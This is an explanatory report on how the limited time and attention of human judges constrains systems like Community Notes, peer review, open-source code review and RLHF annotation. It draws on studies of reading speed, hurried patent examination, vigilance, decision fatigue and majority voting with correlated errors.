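# How the Number of Judgements People Can Make Limits Systems That Depend on Human Judgement

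## Systems that run on human judgement, and the limit they share

Community Notes is the crowd fact-checking programme of the social network X. Volunteers write short corrections, called notes, to posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, counted 77,510 notes that people and AI programs proposed in February 2026, or about 2,770 a day. Purnell assumes that one rating takes a minute and a half, including reading the post, weighing the note and its sources, and ticking the reasons for the rating. At that speed, one person would need 69 hours to rate a single day's notes, and a volunteer who spends half an hour every evening could rate 20 notes each time.

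Many other institutions also let anyone offer work and rely on a large number of independent people to decide what to accept. AI has made it easy to offer work, but each decision still takes someone's time and attention.

In this report, a *submission* is an item awaiting judgement, such as a proposed note, a scientific paper, a change to a program's code or a disputed claim. A *judgement* is one person's evaluation of one submission, such as a rating, review, label or vote. A *judge* is anyone who makes judgements, whatever the system calls them. A *verdict* is the system's decision on a submission, based on one judgement or hundreds. For example, a volunteer's rating of a note on X as "helpful" is a judgement, and the decision to display the note is a verdict. A system is *decentralised* if its verdicts come from many independent judges under a public rule, rather than from a single editor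 or owner.

### Who submits and who judges

Submitting work and judging it are separate jobs, even when the same people do both, as when researchers submit papers to a conference and review other people's papers for it. In open-source software, the effort of submitting used to keep the two jobs in some balance. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the earlier arrangement at Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, where anyone who had learned the project well enough to write a pull request (a proposed change to the code) had shown commitment and was owed a proper review.

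The bargain broke down in the autumn of 2026. Open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened twelve in under three hours. If a careful review takes half an hour, those twelve would take six hours to review. Lamb's explanation is that a pull request now takes much less effort to create than to review. The asymmetry is official policy on X, where AI accounts may write notes but may not rate them. Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk* points out that people have to spend more time rating as a result.

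Crowd fact-checking is one of six kinds of system that matter here. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have also adopted versions of it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme at X.

In peer review, experts who had no part in a paper evaluate it before a journal or conference accepts it. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that most reviewers are unpaid and that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the work. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning meeting, received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, a little over four each (ICLR, 2026). An editor or conference chair usually makes the final decision, so peer review is only partly decentralised.

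Open-source maintainers, the people with the right to change a project's code, decide which proposed changes to accept. Often one maintainer's approval is enough.

Unlike a journal, which reviews papers before publishing them, Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately. Volunteers called patrollers look through recent changes afterwards and undo the bad ones, so an edit that nobody checks stays up.

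Companies that train AI models pay annotators to compare two answers from a model and pick the better one, then train the model on those choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is the least decentralised of the six systems because a single owner runs it, but its judgements have a visible price.

Online juries and token votes are the newest of these systems. An online jury is a small panel, often drawn by lot from a pool of volunteers, that settles a dispute, for instance between a freelancer and a client. In a token vote, people who hold a project's digital tokens vote on proposals to spend its money or change its software, usually with more votes for those who hold more tokens, in proportion to their holdings.

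### The constraint

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writing about patent offices, courts and peer review, put the limit that these systems share into one inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of submissions in a period, and L is the time needed to judge each one at the depth the system requires. The *load* is V × L. The *judging capacity*, C, is the total time judges can give in that period at that depth. *Coverage* is the share of the load that this capacity can meet, which is C / (V × L), capped at 1.

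Suppose a site receives 1,000 submissions a week and wants five judgements on each, at six minutes a judgement. L is then 30 minutes and the load is 500 hours a week. If 250 volunteers each give two hours a week, C is also 500 hours and coverage is 1.

Now submissions triple to 3,000 a week while the number of volunteers stays the same. The load rises to 1,500 hours and coverage drops to one third. The site is 1,000 hours short every week, and its managers have four options. They can have 1,000 submissions judged properly and leave the other 2,000 in a queue that grows by 2,000 each week. They can keep five judgements per submission but cut each to two minutes, or keep the six minutes and collect fewer than two judgements per submission. They can also turn submissions away unread. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) is a biologist's account of a journal doing this to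 him or her. The journal explained in its rejection letter that submissions had risen dramatically and reviewing capacity had not kept pace.

Tripling is a plausible assumption. ICLR had 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting. A table from a post by the researcher Denny Zhou, relayed by Hiemstra (2026), gives 55,972 for the next meeting, 2.9 times as many.

When reviewers can't fully judge every submission, the effects are also hard to see, because, as Naito argues, an institution learns only about the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose one submission in ten is faulty, a full set of judgements catches 80% of the faults, and anything unjudged goes through. In the quiet week there are 100 faulty submissions, of which judges catch 80 and miss 20. After the tripling there are 300, but judges still have time for only 1,000 submissions, so they still catch 80 and 220 get through. Anyone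 who tracks the number of faults caught sees 80 in both weeks and no reason for alarm.

That calculation applies to Wikipedia, where an unchecked edit stays visible. X hides notes that haven't been judged, so the loss there is good corrections that readers never see.

C counts hours of judgement at the required depth, not people. X reported roughly 1.3 million Community Notes contributors in November 2025, but *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by ISD, a non-profit that studies online disinformation, shows the volume of ratings staying roughly flat over two years. Capacity can also grow quickly. Verma reports that submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence roughly doubled, to nearly 29,000, while the committee that oversees reviewing tripled to 28,000 people. The committee grew faster than the submissions,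 but whether the hours of competent reviewing did too depends on who the new members were.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, which seems too modest for half of it, since people with 500 hours available cannot do 1,500 hours of judging. The uncertain half concerns L, how far judges can cut the time per item before their judgements lose their value. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), who study the approval of AI-written code in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, expect a sharp break. They argue that once the ratio between the rate at which decisions arrive and the rate at which a person can understand them passes some threshold, reviewers stop checking altogether and approve code based on signals such as a passed automatic test. They offer no measurements, but Naito cites some from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions leave them fewer hours per application search less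 and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. That looks more like a gradual decline than a sharp break, although losing some hours per case is a much smaller change than facing ten times the cases.

Even enough hours in total does not mean enough hours on each submission, as Community Notes illustrates. Purnell writes that the programme receives far more notes than its volunteers can evaluate, but Purnell's totals for September 2025 to March 2026 are 33.6 million ratings on 423,915 notes, an average of 79 per note. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs ten ratings before X can display it. Spread evenly, the ratings would have given every note nearly eight times that minimum.

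The ratings were spread very unevenly. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still undecided in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. Volunteers choose what to rate, and notes on posts that few people see get too few ratings. Contested notes can need far more than ten, so the average number of ratings per note overstates the spare capacity. Meeting the condition V × L ≤ C is necessary for judging everything properly, but a system can meet it and still leave much of its queue unjudged.

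### Too many and too hard

Judges may receive more items than they have time for, or items that are too difficult for them. Extra hours solve the first problem but do much less for the second. A rater who cannot follow a statistical argument after six minutes may well be unable to follow it after sixty, and adding a hundred raters with the same gap in their knowledge will not help.

AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, sketch one such method for fact-checking, in which one AI system attacks a note, another defends it, and a human rater decides between them. This report is about the limit on how many judgements people can make, and difficulty affects that limit because harder items take longer to judge, which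 raises L.

Longer judgements can reduce coverage as much as a large increase in submissions. Li and colleagues warn that language models may become able to build a seemingly robust body of evidence for nearly any claim. If that raises the time per judgement in the worked example from six minutes to twelve, coverage falls to one half with no extra submissions. If submissions also triple, coverage falls to one sixth.

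L varies enormously between items that count the same in V. Naito compares a patent application that has three claims and ten pages with one that has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Reviewers also do more than evaluate. They first have to work out whether a statement is a reported fact, an inference or an opinion, and afterwards they have to act on the result, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. Overloaded judges can leave out the reasons. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers usually gave no reason when they closed or flagged low-quality AI submissions. Submitters can also lower L. Lamb describes a change that had more than 1,200 lines when it was submitted and 191 when it was accepted after several revisions.

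Some submissions stay undecided because the judges disagree, and more time or skill may not settle the disagreement. The length of a queue therefore overstates how much judging capacity is missing. Of the 22,499 AI-written notes that X still listed as needing more ratings, Purnell classed only 7,040 as short of ratings. A filter held back the rest because too much of their support came from one political side. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes one such case, a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers answered it quickly, and both people and AI programs proposed notes, but none of the notes got through the rating process.

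### What the judges are there for

Software is an obvious substitute when human judges are scarce, but whether it would work depends on why people do the judging. When ICLR's organisers explained their cap on the number of papers per author for 2027, they asked why experts should assess papers at all, when anyone who wants to present could set up a poster. Human judges may provide accuracy, accountability or legitimacy, and systems differ in how much of each they need.

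Accuracy is the easiest to test. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has, and it takes someone who knows the system to notice. Lamb admits that human contributors make the same mistakes. For Community Notes, Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. That is impressive for a crowd, but the figure covers one subject and doesn't separate what the raters contributed from what the writers did. Where accuracy is all that matters, one can decide whether to replace people with a model by giving both the same items, comparing their answers with the truth, and keeping whichever does better. Paid annotation is harder to test this way, because an annotator's preference between two answers is itself the fact that the developers want to learn, and a model's guess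 at it has to be checked against real preferences.

Accountability means that somebody answers for a verdict. Naito argues that AI cannot take over this duty by checking other AI, because the checker also makes errors and somebody has to verify it in turn. But human reviewers also err, and no institution re-reviews everything they approve. The argument is stronger if it is about consequences, because a maintainer who merges a harmful change can lose their reputation, while a model has no reputation that it could care about. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that responsibility requires both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand it, defined by time, attention and access to the underlying material. By that standard, naming a human approver is not enough. An approver with three thousand items and time for one thousand has the authority to approve them all but lacks the capacity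 to understand most of them.

Legitimacy is people's willingness to accept a verdict because of who reached it. DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several campaigns, observes that people who distrust professional fact-checkers may still take a crowd's correction seriously. Li and colleagues go further, arguing that trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them. They don't test this claim, and three of them work on Community Notes at X. If they are right, using an AI rater would reduce the programme's legitimacy even if the AI were perfectly accurate.

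Replacing human judgement with a program matters much more in some systems than in others. Hardly any Wikipedia readers mind whether a person or a program removes an obscenity from an article. In a token vote, however, even if a program predicted every holder's choice correctly, the holders would not have made the decision themselves.

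## How many judgements one person can make

The number of judgements a person can make depends on how many hours they have and how fast they can judge. The most basic estimate of human speed comes from a neuroscience paper, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which estimates the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion bits.

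### What 10 bits a second measures

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To find a person's rate, researchers work out how many different things the person could have done in a given time, adjust for some being more likely than others, and take the logarithm to base 2. Meister gives a simplified calculation in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*. A typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is roughly 2 to the power of 10, so the rate is about 10 bits per second.

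An expert typist can type 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, rather than the five or six it would carry if all the dozens of keys on a keyboard were equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

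People take in information slowly even when their hands have almost nothing to do. Zheng and Meister give the example of a contest in which players study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so the player took in about 65 bits, at a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits a second.

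Since the early 1950s, psychologists have measured how fast people process information. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how Hick varied the number of options in a simple reaction task and found that reaction time rose by the same amount each time the number doubled. People therefore gained information at a constant rate however many options they had. Zheng and Meister put the rate in these tasks at about 5 bits a second.

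Ten bits per second is an approximation. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the range as about five to 20, but Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects, 39 for speech and 13 for listening. Listeners keep up with speakers, and most of the gap between the speech and listening figures comes from how much of the predictability of language each calculation removes.

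Critics mostly dispute how widely the estimate applies. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain implants, Jiang (2026) stresses that the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a key harder doesn't increase it. Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether the brain handles plans and meanings at a faster rate internally.

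Jiang's point matters for judges, though the objection about movement hardly does. A yes-or-no vote carries at most one bit. At 10 bits a second, a person could cast a vote every tenth of a second, or 216,000 in six hours, and nobody judges anything at that pace. The 10-bit estimate describes how fast people can express choices. Judges spend their time on the reading and thinking before a vote, hardly any of which shows up in the vote itself.

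Reading speed gives a more useful limit. At five bits a word, as in the typing calculation, reading at 28 to 45 bits a second is about 340 to 540 words a minute. The minute and a half that Purnell allows for rating a community note is enough to read 500 to 800 words, with no time left to think about them. That easily covers a post and a note, but may not cover a long article cited as a source as well, so at that speed many raters must be skimming the sources or trusting them unread.

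### Time per judgement

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) timed 1,128 Americans as they rated news articles from the headline and opening lines alone. Each rating took 35.7 seconds on average, although it covered seven scales and a choice between true, misleading, false and "can't tell". Professional fact-checkers, who researched the same articles, had up to 30 minutes for each. If people rated community notes at the crowd's speed, rating every note from an average day in February 2026 once would take 27 hours instead of Purnell's 69. But the crowd had no sources to weigh, so Purnell's assumption is probably closer for anyone who rates notes properly.

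Judgements used to train AI models take from under a minute to several minutes each. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 chatbot conversations for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. They took a little under a minute per judgement on average, not counting long pauses. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), people comparing two pieces of music listened to each for 22.8 seconds on average, or about 46 seconds per comparison. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question.

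In the seven-minute task, annotators spent most of their time reading the answers and deciding between them. When they also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked in both answers, the average rose only from 419 to 455 seconds. But the evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* spent another four and a half to five minutes per item talking through their reasoning, about five times as long as they took to make the judgement.

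Professional decisions take longer still. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on a Swedish medical helpline who decide how urgently each caller needs care. Their median call lasted 6.6 minutes. Examiners at the US Patent Office spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

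The table converts these times into judgements per working day, assuming six hours of uninterrupted judging. The times for moderating a post, reviewing code and refereeing a paper are assumed round numbers.

| Task | Time per judgement | Basis | Judgements in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderating a post | 30 seconds | Assumed | 720 |
| Rating a headline and opening lines | 35.7 seconds | Measured, Allen and colleagues | 605 |
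| Comparing two pieces of music | 46 seconds, listening only | Measured, *CMI-RewardBench* | 470 |
| Judging a chatbot conversation | 57 seconds | Measured, *PERSONAJUDGE* | 380 |
| Rating a community note | 90 seconds | Assumed, Purnell | 240 |
| Deciding how urgent a call is | 6.6 minutes (median) | Measured, Andersson and colleagues | 55 |
| Choosing between two long answers | 7 minutes | Measured, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | 52 |
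| Reviewing a code change | 30 minutes | Assumed | 12 |
| Refereeing a paper | 5 hours | Assumed | 1 |
| Examining a patent application | 19 hours | Reported average, Frakes and Wasserman | 1 every three days |

The figures in the last column are too high, as the nurses' records show. The same calculation gives the nurses 55 calls in six hours, but they took 21 in a typical shift of six to eight hours. Some calls ran much longer than the median, nearly five minutes passed between calls on average, partly for writing up the case, and the nurses had breaks and sometimes other duties. If note raters lost the same share of their time, they would rate fewer than 100 notes instead of 240. Anyone who estimates a system's capacity from how long single judgements take should expect perhaps half of that estimate.

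### What judges lose when they hurry

An overloaded system can get more judgements from the same people by giving them less time for each. But people who decide sooner have gathered less evidence, so they are wrong more often. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off.

In a simple model of the trade-off between speed and accuracy, a judge answers yes-or-no questions, and each minute of study adds equally useful evidence with independent noise. The strength of the evidence relative to the noise then grows with the square root of the time spent. If the judge is right 84% of the time with six minutes per item, accuracy falls to 76% with three minutes and 69% with a minute and a half. In an hour, the judge gets about eight items right and two wrong at the slowest pace, and about 28 right and 12 wrong at the fastest. Hurrying is worthwhile if a wrong verdict does little harm and an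 unjudged item does a lot. Otherwise it can be much worse than leaving the extra items unjudged.

The best evidence from a real institution comes from the US Patent Office. Frakes and Wasserman studied more than a million applications it decided between 2002 and 2012. The office sets the hours an examiner gets for each application by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts those hours by 10 to 15%. Applications are assigned more or less at random within a field, so the researchers could follow the same examiner through several promotions and see what changed. Some promotions and pay rises did not change the hours, and examiners were promoted at different rates, which helped to separate the effect of the time allowed from the effects of experience and rank.

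With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. Cutting the time roughly in half raised the share of applications granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Frakes and Wasserman also give this as a relative increase of 15 to 28%, which implies that examiners granted about two thirds of applications before the increase. Examiners with half the time therefore refused about 30% to 60% fewer applications.

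A higher grant rate alone wouldn't prove that the extra patents were bad, since the slower examiners might have been too strict. Frakes and Wasserman therefore checked whether the same inventors also won patents in Europe and Japan, where the offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. The inventors won those patents less often after examiners received promotions that cut their examination time.

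*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) found the same pattern in drug patents. After an examiner was promoted, the share of their "secondary" patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. Secondary patents cover features such as how a patient takes a drug, and their novelty is hard to assess. Promotion had no such effect on patents for active ingredients, whose chemical structures make searching easier. When the US patent office gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010, the quality of secondary patents rose. This is good evidence that time was the cause, because the extra hours had nothing to do with promotion.

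When people lack the time or effort to judge a case properly, the institution's default determines which kind of error they make. US law presumes that an applicant deserves a patent unless the examiner can give reasons against it, so an examiner who runs out of time grants the patent. X hides Community Notes by default, so good notes stay hidden when raters put in too little effort.

Volunteers can also save effort by skipping difficult items, which examiners cannot do. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) compared what happened to notes on about 2,250 vaccine-related posts on X with the opinions of 382 survey participants on how hard each claim was to check. The harder a claim seemed, the less likely it was to get a note that raters found helpful. Wack and colleagues attribute this to raters' reluctance to make the effort, but hard claims may also divide raters more,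 which would keep their notes hidden too. If effort is the main reason, the average time per rating is misleadingly short because volunteers skip the slow items.

### Long watches and rare errors

Even with enough time for each item, people get worse at spotting faults when they watch for a long time or when faults are rare.

The decline over time is known as the vigilance decrement. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed targets late in their shifts. He had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial once a second for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times in each half hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and they did no better in the remaining hour.

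A double jump is over in a second, but a reviewer can go back to a paper or a code change. The experiment therefore applies best to people who monitor a stream, such as Wikipedia patrollers watching recent edits. It also suggests an advantage of large crowds, since each volunteer can rate notes for half an hour and stop at about the point where Mackworth's watchers got worse.

Mackworth's signals were also rare, about one step in 150, and rarity itself makes people miss more. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-ray images. When half the pictures contained a tool, searchers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who seldom find anything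 get used to answering "no" and give up sooner.

People may have made some of those errors by pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* that the effect persisted in a harder task resembling baggage screening. Most reviewing is more like the harder task, but the percentages are unlikely to be exactly the same for people who read text.

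More accurate submissions can be harder to check. If judges examine 1,000 submissions and 100 are faulty, then at the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues reported, they catch 84 of the faults and miss 16. If submitters improve until only ten submissions are faulty, judges catch seven and miss three. Fewer faults reach readers, but judges now examine 143 submissions for every fault they find, up from 12, and they are nearly twice as likely to miss each fault.

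The improvement can also vanish if volume grows. With ten times as many submissions, a 1% fault rate again means 100 faults, and judges miss 30 of them, up from 16, even if they find time to review every submission. Naito makes a similar argument about AI output in fields where errors do severe harm. More accurate AI reduces the time reviewers spend judging, but largely because they check less when errors are rare. The work that follows a verdict does not shrink, and it can grow if reviewers accept more submissions.

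Checking less is often sensible. A reviewer who knows that 99 in 100 submissions are sound loses little by approving them quickly if the bad one would do only ordinary damage. Quick approval is most dangerous when one bad submission can do great harm, as a malicious change to widely used software can. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, may increase this danger when the submission comes from a machine.

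### Decision fatigue

The evidence for *decision fatigue*, the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse, is much weaker than many people think.

The most famous example of decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and that the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. The paper suggested that tired judges fall back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner in prison.

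That explanation works only if the cases late in a session resemble the early ones. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, reported that the boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers last, and those prisoners seldom win parole. Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, showed that sensible planning could also produce part of the pattern, even if judges don't tire. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so if a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last cases of the session will mostly be refusals.

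Studies of doctors face the same difficulty. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) examined 262,456 consultations by 2,909 Australian doctors. It predicted that as doctors tired, they would prescribe more of the drugs that patients ask for and fewer of the preventive drugs that patients need persuading to take. With every 15 further patients in a day, the odds of prescribing antibiotics rose by 8.7%, while the odds fell by about a fifth for cholesterol-lowering statins and by a quarter for osteoporosis drugs. Prescriptions of opioids and benzodiazepine sedatives were also expected to rise. Opioids showed no clear change, and benzodiazepines fell, though that fall was not replicated in a second set of data.

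Three of the five predictions came true. Maier and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, sex and several other characteristics, but not for the reason the patient came in. If people with sudden infections get the late appointments and people with chronic conditions book the early ones, antibiotic prescribing will rise and statin prescribing will fall through the day even if no doctor gets tired.

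*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) treats the effect as real and identifies ten causes from 23 studies. Only two of the studies concern judges. The larger, with 39,157 cases, found small and inconsistent effects on decisions about bail and release, and the smaller covered just two judges. Counting studies doesn't help much, because most of them share the parole study's weakness of observing a sequence of decisions that someone else arranged.

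Andersson and colleagues designed their study of the Swedish helpline to avoid this. Calls went to whichever nurse was next, so nobody sorted the patients. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived, and both groups took calls from the same pool. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls on average, while the second had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. The study also compared calls just before and just after breaks. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before they saw the data, so they couldn't choose whichever pattern looked most like fatigue.

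The researchers predicted that tired nurses would choose their own most common rating more often and would rate calls as more urgent to be safe. They found no evidence of either in 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses. Every main test favoured "no difference" over the predicted effect by a factor of more than 22. In their earlier pilot data, they had looked only at how ratings changed with the time of day, as many previous studies had done. They saw a pattern that could be mistaken for decision fatigue, but it may only have reflected which patients call at which hour.

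This is the strongest single test of the idea, and it should outweigh a large number of studies that track decisions through the day. A smaller effect, or one limited to particular kinds of work, is still possible. Andersson and colleagues measured whether the nurses' ratings shifted, not whether they were correct, so they could have missed fatigue that made ratings more erratic without pushing them in one direction. The nurses were also trained professionals who took about 21 varied calls a shift, with breaks. An annotator who labels 380 chatbot conversations in a day does much more monotonous work, and we can infer little from the helpline data about how good the last hundred labels will be.

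## How many judgements one verdict needs

Most decentralised systems ask several people to judge each submission, which multiplies the work. In Purnell's example, rating each of a day's community notes once would take 69 hours, so giving each note the ten ratings it effectively needs would take about 690 hours.

In the simple model of speed and accuracy from the last section, giving one judge more time works better than adding judges. A judge who is right 84% of the time after six minutes is right almost 99% of the time after thirty. Five such judges who take six minutes each also use thirty minutes in total, but their majority is right only 97% of the time, because a vote doesn't record how strong each judge's evidence was.

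But giving a judge more time may not fix a gap in their knowledge or a dislike of the author, and without a trusted editor, it's hard to tell when a judge has either problem. Asking several people protects against one judge's flaws, provided the others don't share them.

### Majority voting

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic calculation for majority verdicts in 1785. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each of five judges is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All five are right 16.8% of the time, and exactly four are right 36.0% of the time. Exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, because there are ten ways to choose the three and each has a probability of 0.7³ × 0.3². The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, rising to 92% with 11 judges and 95% with 15.

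Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this. If judges are independent and each is right more than half the time, a larger (odd) group is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

Each additional judge helps less than the one before. On 1,000 submissions, going from one judge to five takes 4,000 more judgements and prevents 137 wrong verdicts, which is 29 judgements per wrong verdict prevented. Going from 11 judges to 15 also takes 4,000 more judgements but prevents only 28 wrong verdicts, or one for every 142 judgements.

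The skill of the judges matters more than these differences in panel size. Five judges who are each right 80% of the time reach 94% accuracy as a panel, nearly as good as fifteen judges at 70%. Judges who are each right 60% of the time need a panel of about 65 to reach 95%.

Some judgements have no right answer to check against, so researchers estimate how stable the average rating would be with different raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawing ability, cites an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings in which two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated at 0.39. Averaging eight ratings raised the reliability to 0.84, where 1 means a new set of raters would give the same averages. For its own drawings, *PainterBench* set a target of 0.75, which under its rule required 12 ratings of each drawing for creativity and eight for recognisability.

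### When judges make the same mistakes

Condorcet's calculation depends heavily on the judges' votes being independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret voting doesn't guarantee this. Judges who never meet may still read the same misleading report or share the same background assumptions, which tends to make them wrong about the same items.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one judge's being right has no bearing on whether another is right, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The number of effectively independent judges is

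n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, fifteen judges count as 15 / 3.8, or about four, independent judges. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, or 5 here, so no number of judges counts as more than five. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem in combining estimates and found that the limits tend to be "remarkably low".

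Even tiny correlations matter in large groups. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the example of a trial with 50 patients per doctors' practice and a correlation of 0.019 between patients in the same practice. The trial needs almost twice as many patients as one that assigns patients to treatment individually.

The formula describes the precision of an average, so estimating the accuracy of a vote takes another step. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of AI programs, approximates a correlated vote as an independent vote with the smaller effective number of voters. For people who are right 70% of the time, with ρ = 0.2, this approximation gives an accuracy of 81% with fifteen judges and at most about 84% with any number.

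The true figure can be lower, depending on why the judges' errors are correlated. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) analyses a model in which each judge follows a shared source with probability π and otherwise decides alone. If the source is as reliable as the judges, the correlation ρ equals π², so a correlation of 0.2 means that each judge follows the source about 45% of the time. The last column of the table applies this model to judges who are right 70% of the time.

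| Judges | Majority right, independent judges | Effective number of judges, ρ = 0.2 | Majority right, shared source, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 2.8 | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 3.7 | 76% |
| 15 | 95% | 3.9 | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 4.8 | 70% |

Beyond a handful of judges, adding more makes the verdict worse. When the source is wrong, each judge has only a 39% chance of being right. A small panel sometimes still reaches the right verdict by luck, but a large one almost never does, so its verdicts are only as accurate as the source. For judges who are right 70% of the time, adding judges eventually lowers accuracy once π exceeds about 0.29, a correlation of only 0.08.

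Errors can also be correlated when judges share no source, because some items are harder than others. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half the items and can only guess on the rest. They are right 70% of the time overall, and ρ is 0.19. A huge crowd gets all the easy items right and half the hard ones, or 75% overall. Anyone who calculates panel size from the judges' average accuracy alone will therefore expect far more accurate verdicts than the panel gives.

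### Giving better judges more weight

A majority vote counts a careful judge and a careless one equally. If the probability p that a judge is right were known, and judges' errors were independent, the best weight for that judge's vote would be log(p / (1 − p)). A judge who guesses would get a weight of zero. A judge who is right 90% of the time would outweigh five opposing judges who are each right 60% of the time.

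The people running a system rarely know p, because they would need the right answers to measure it. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that doesn't need those answers, for combining several clinicians' records of the same patients. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) explains that the method alternates between two steps until the estimates settle. The first step takes provisional answers, for instance from a majority vote, and estimates how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. The second uses those error rates to calculate new probabilities for the answers, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable.

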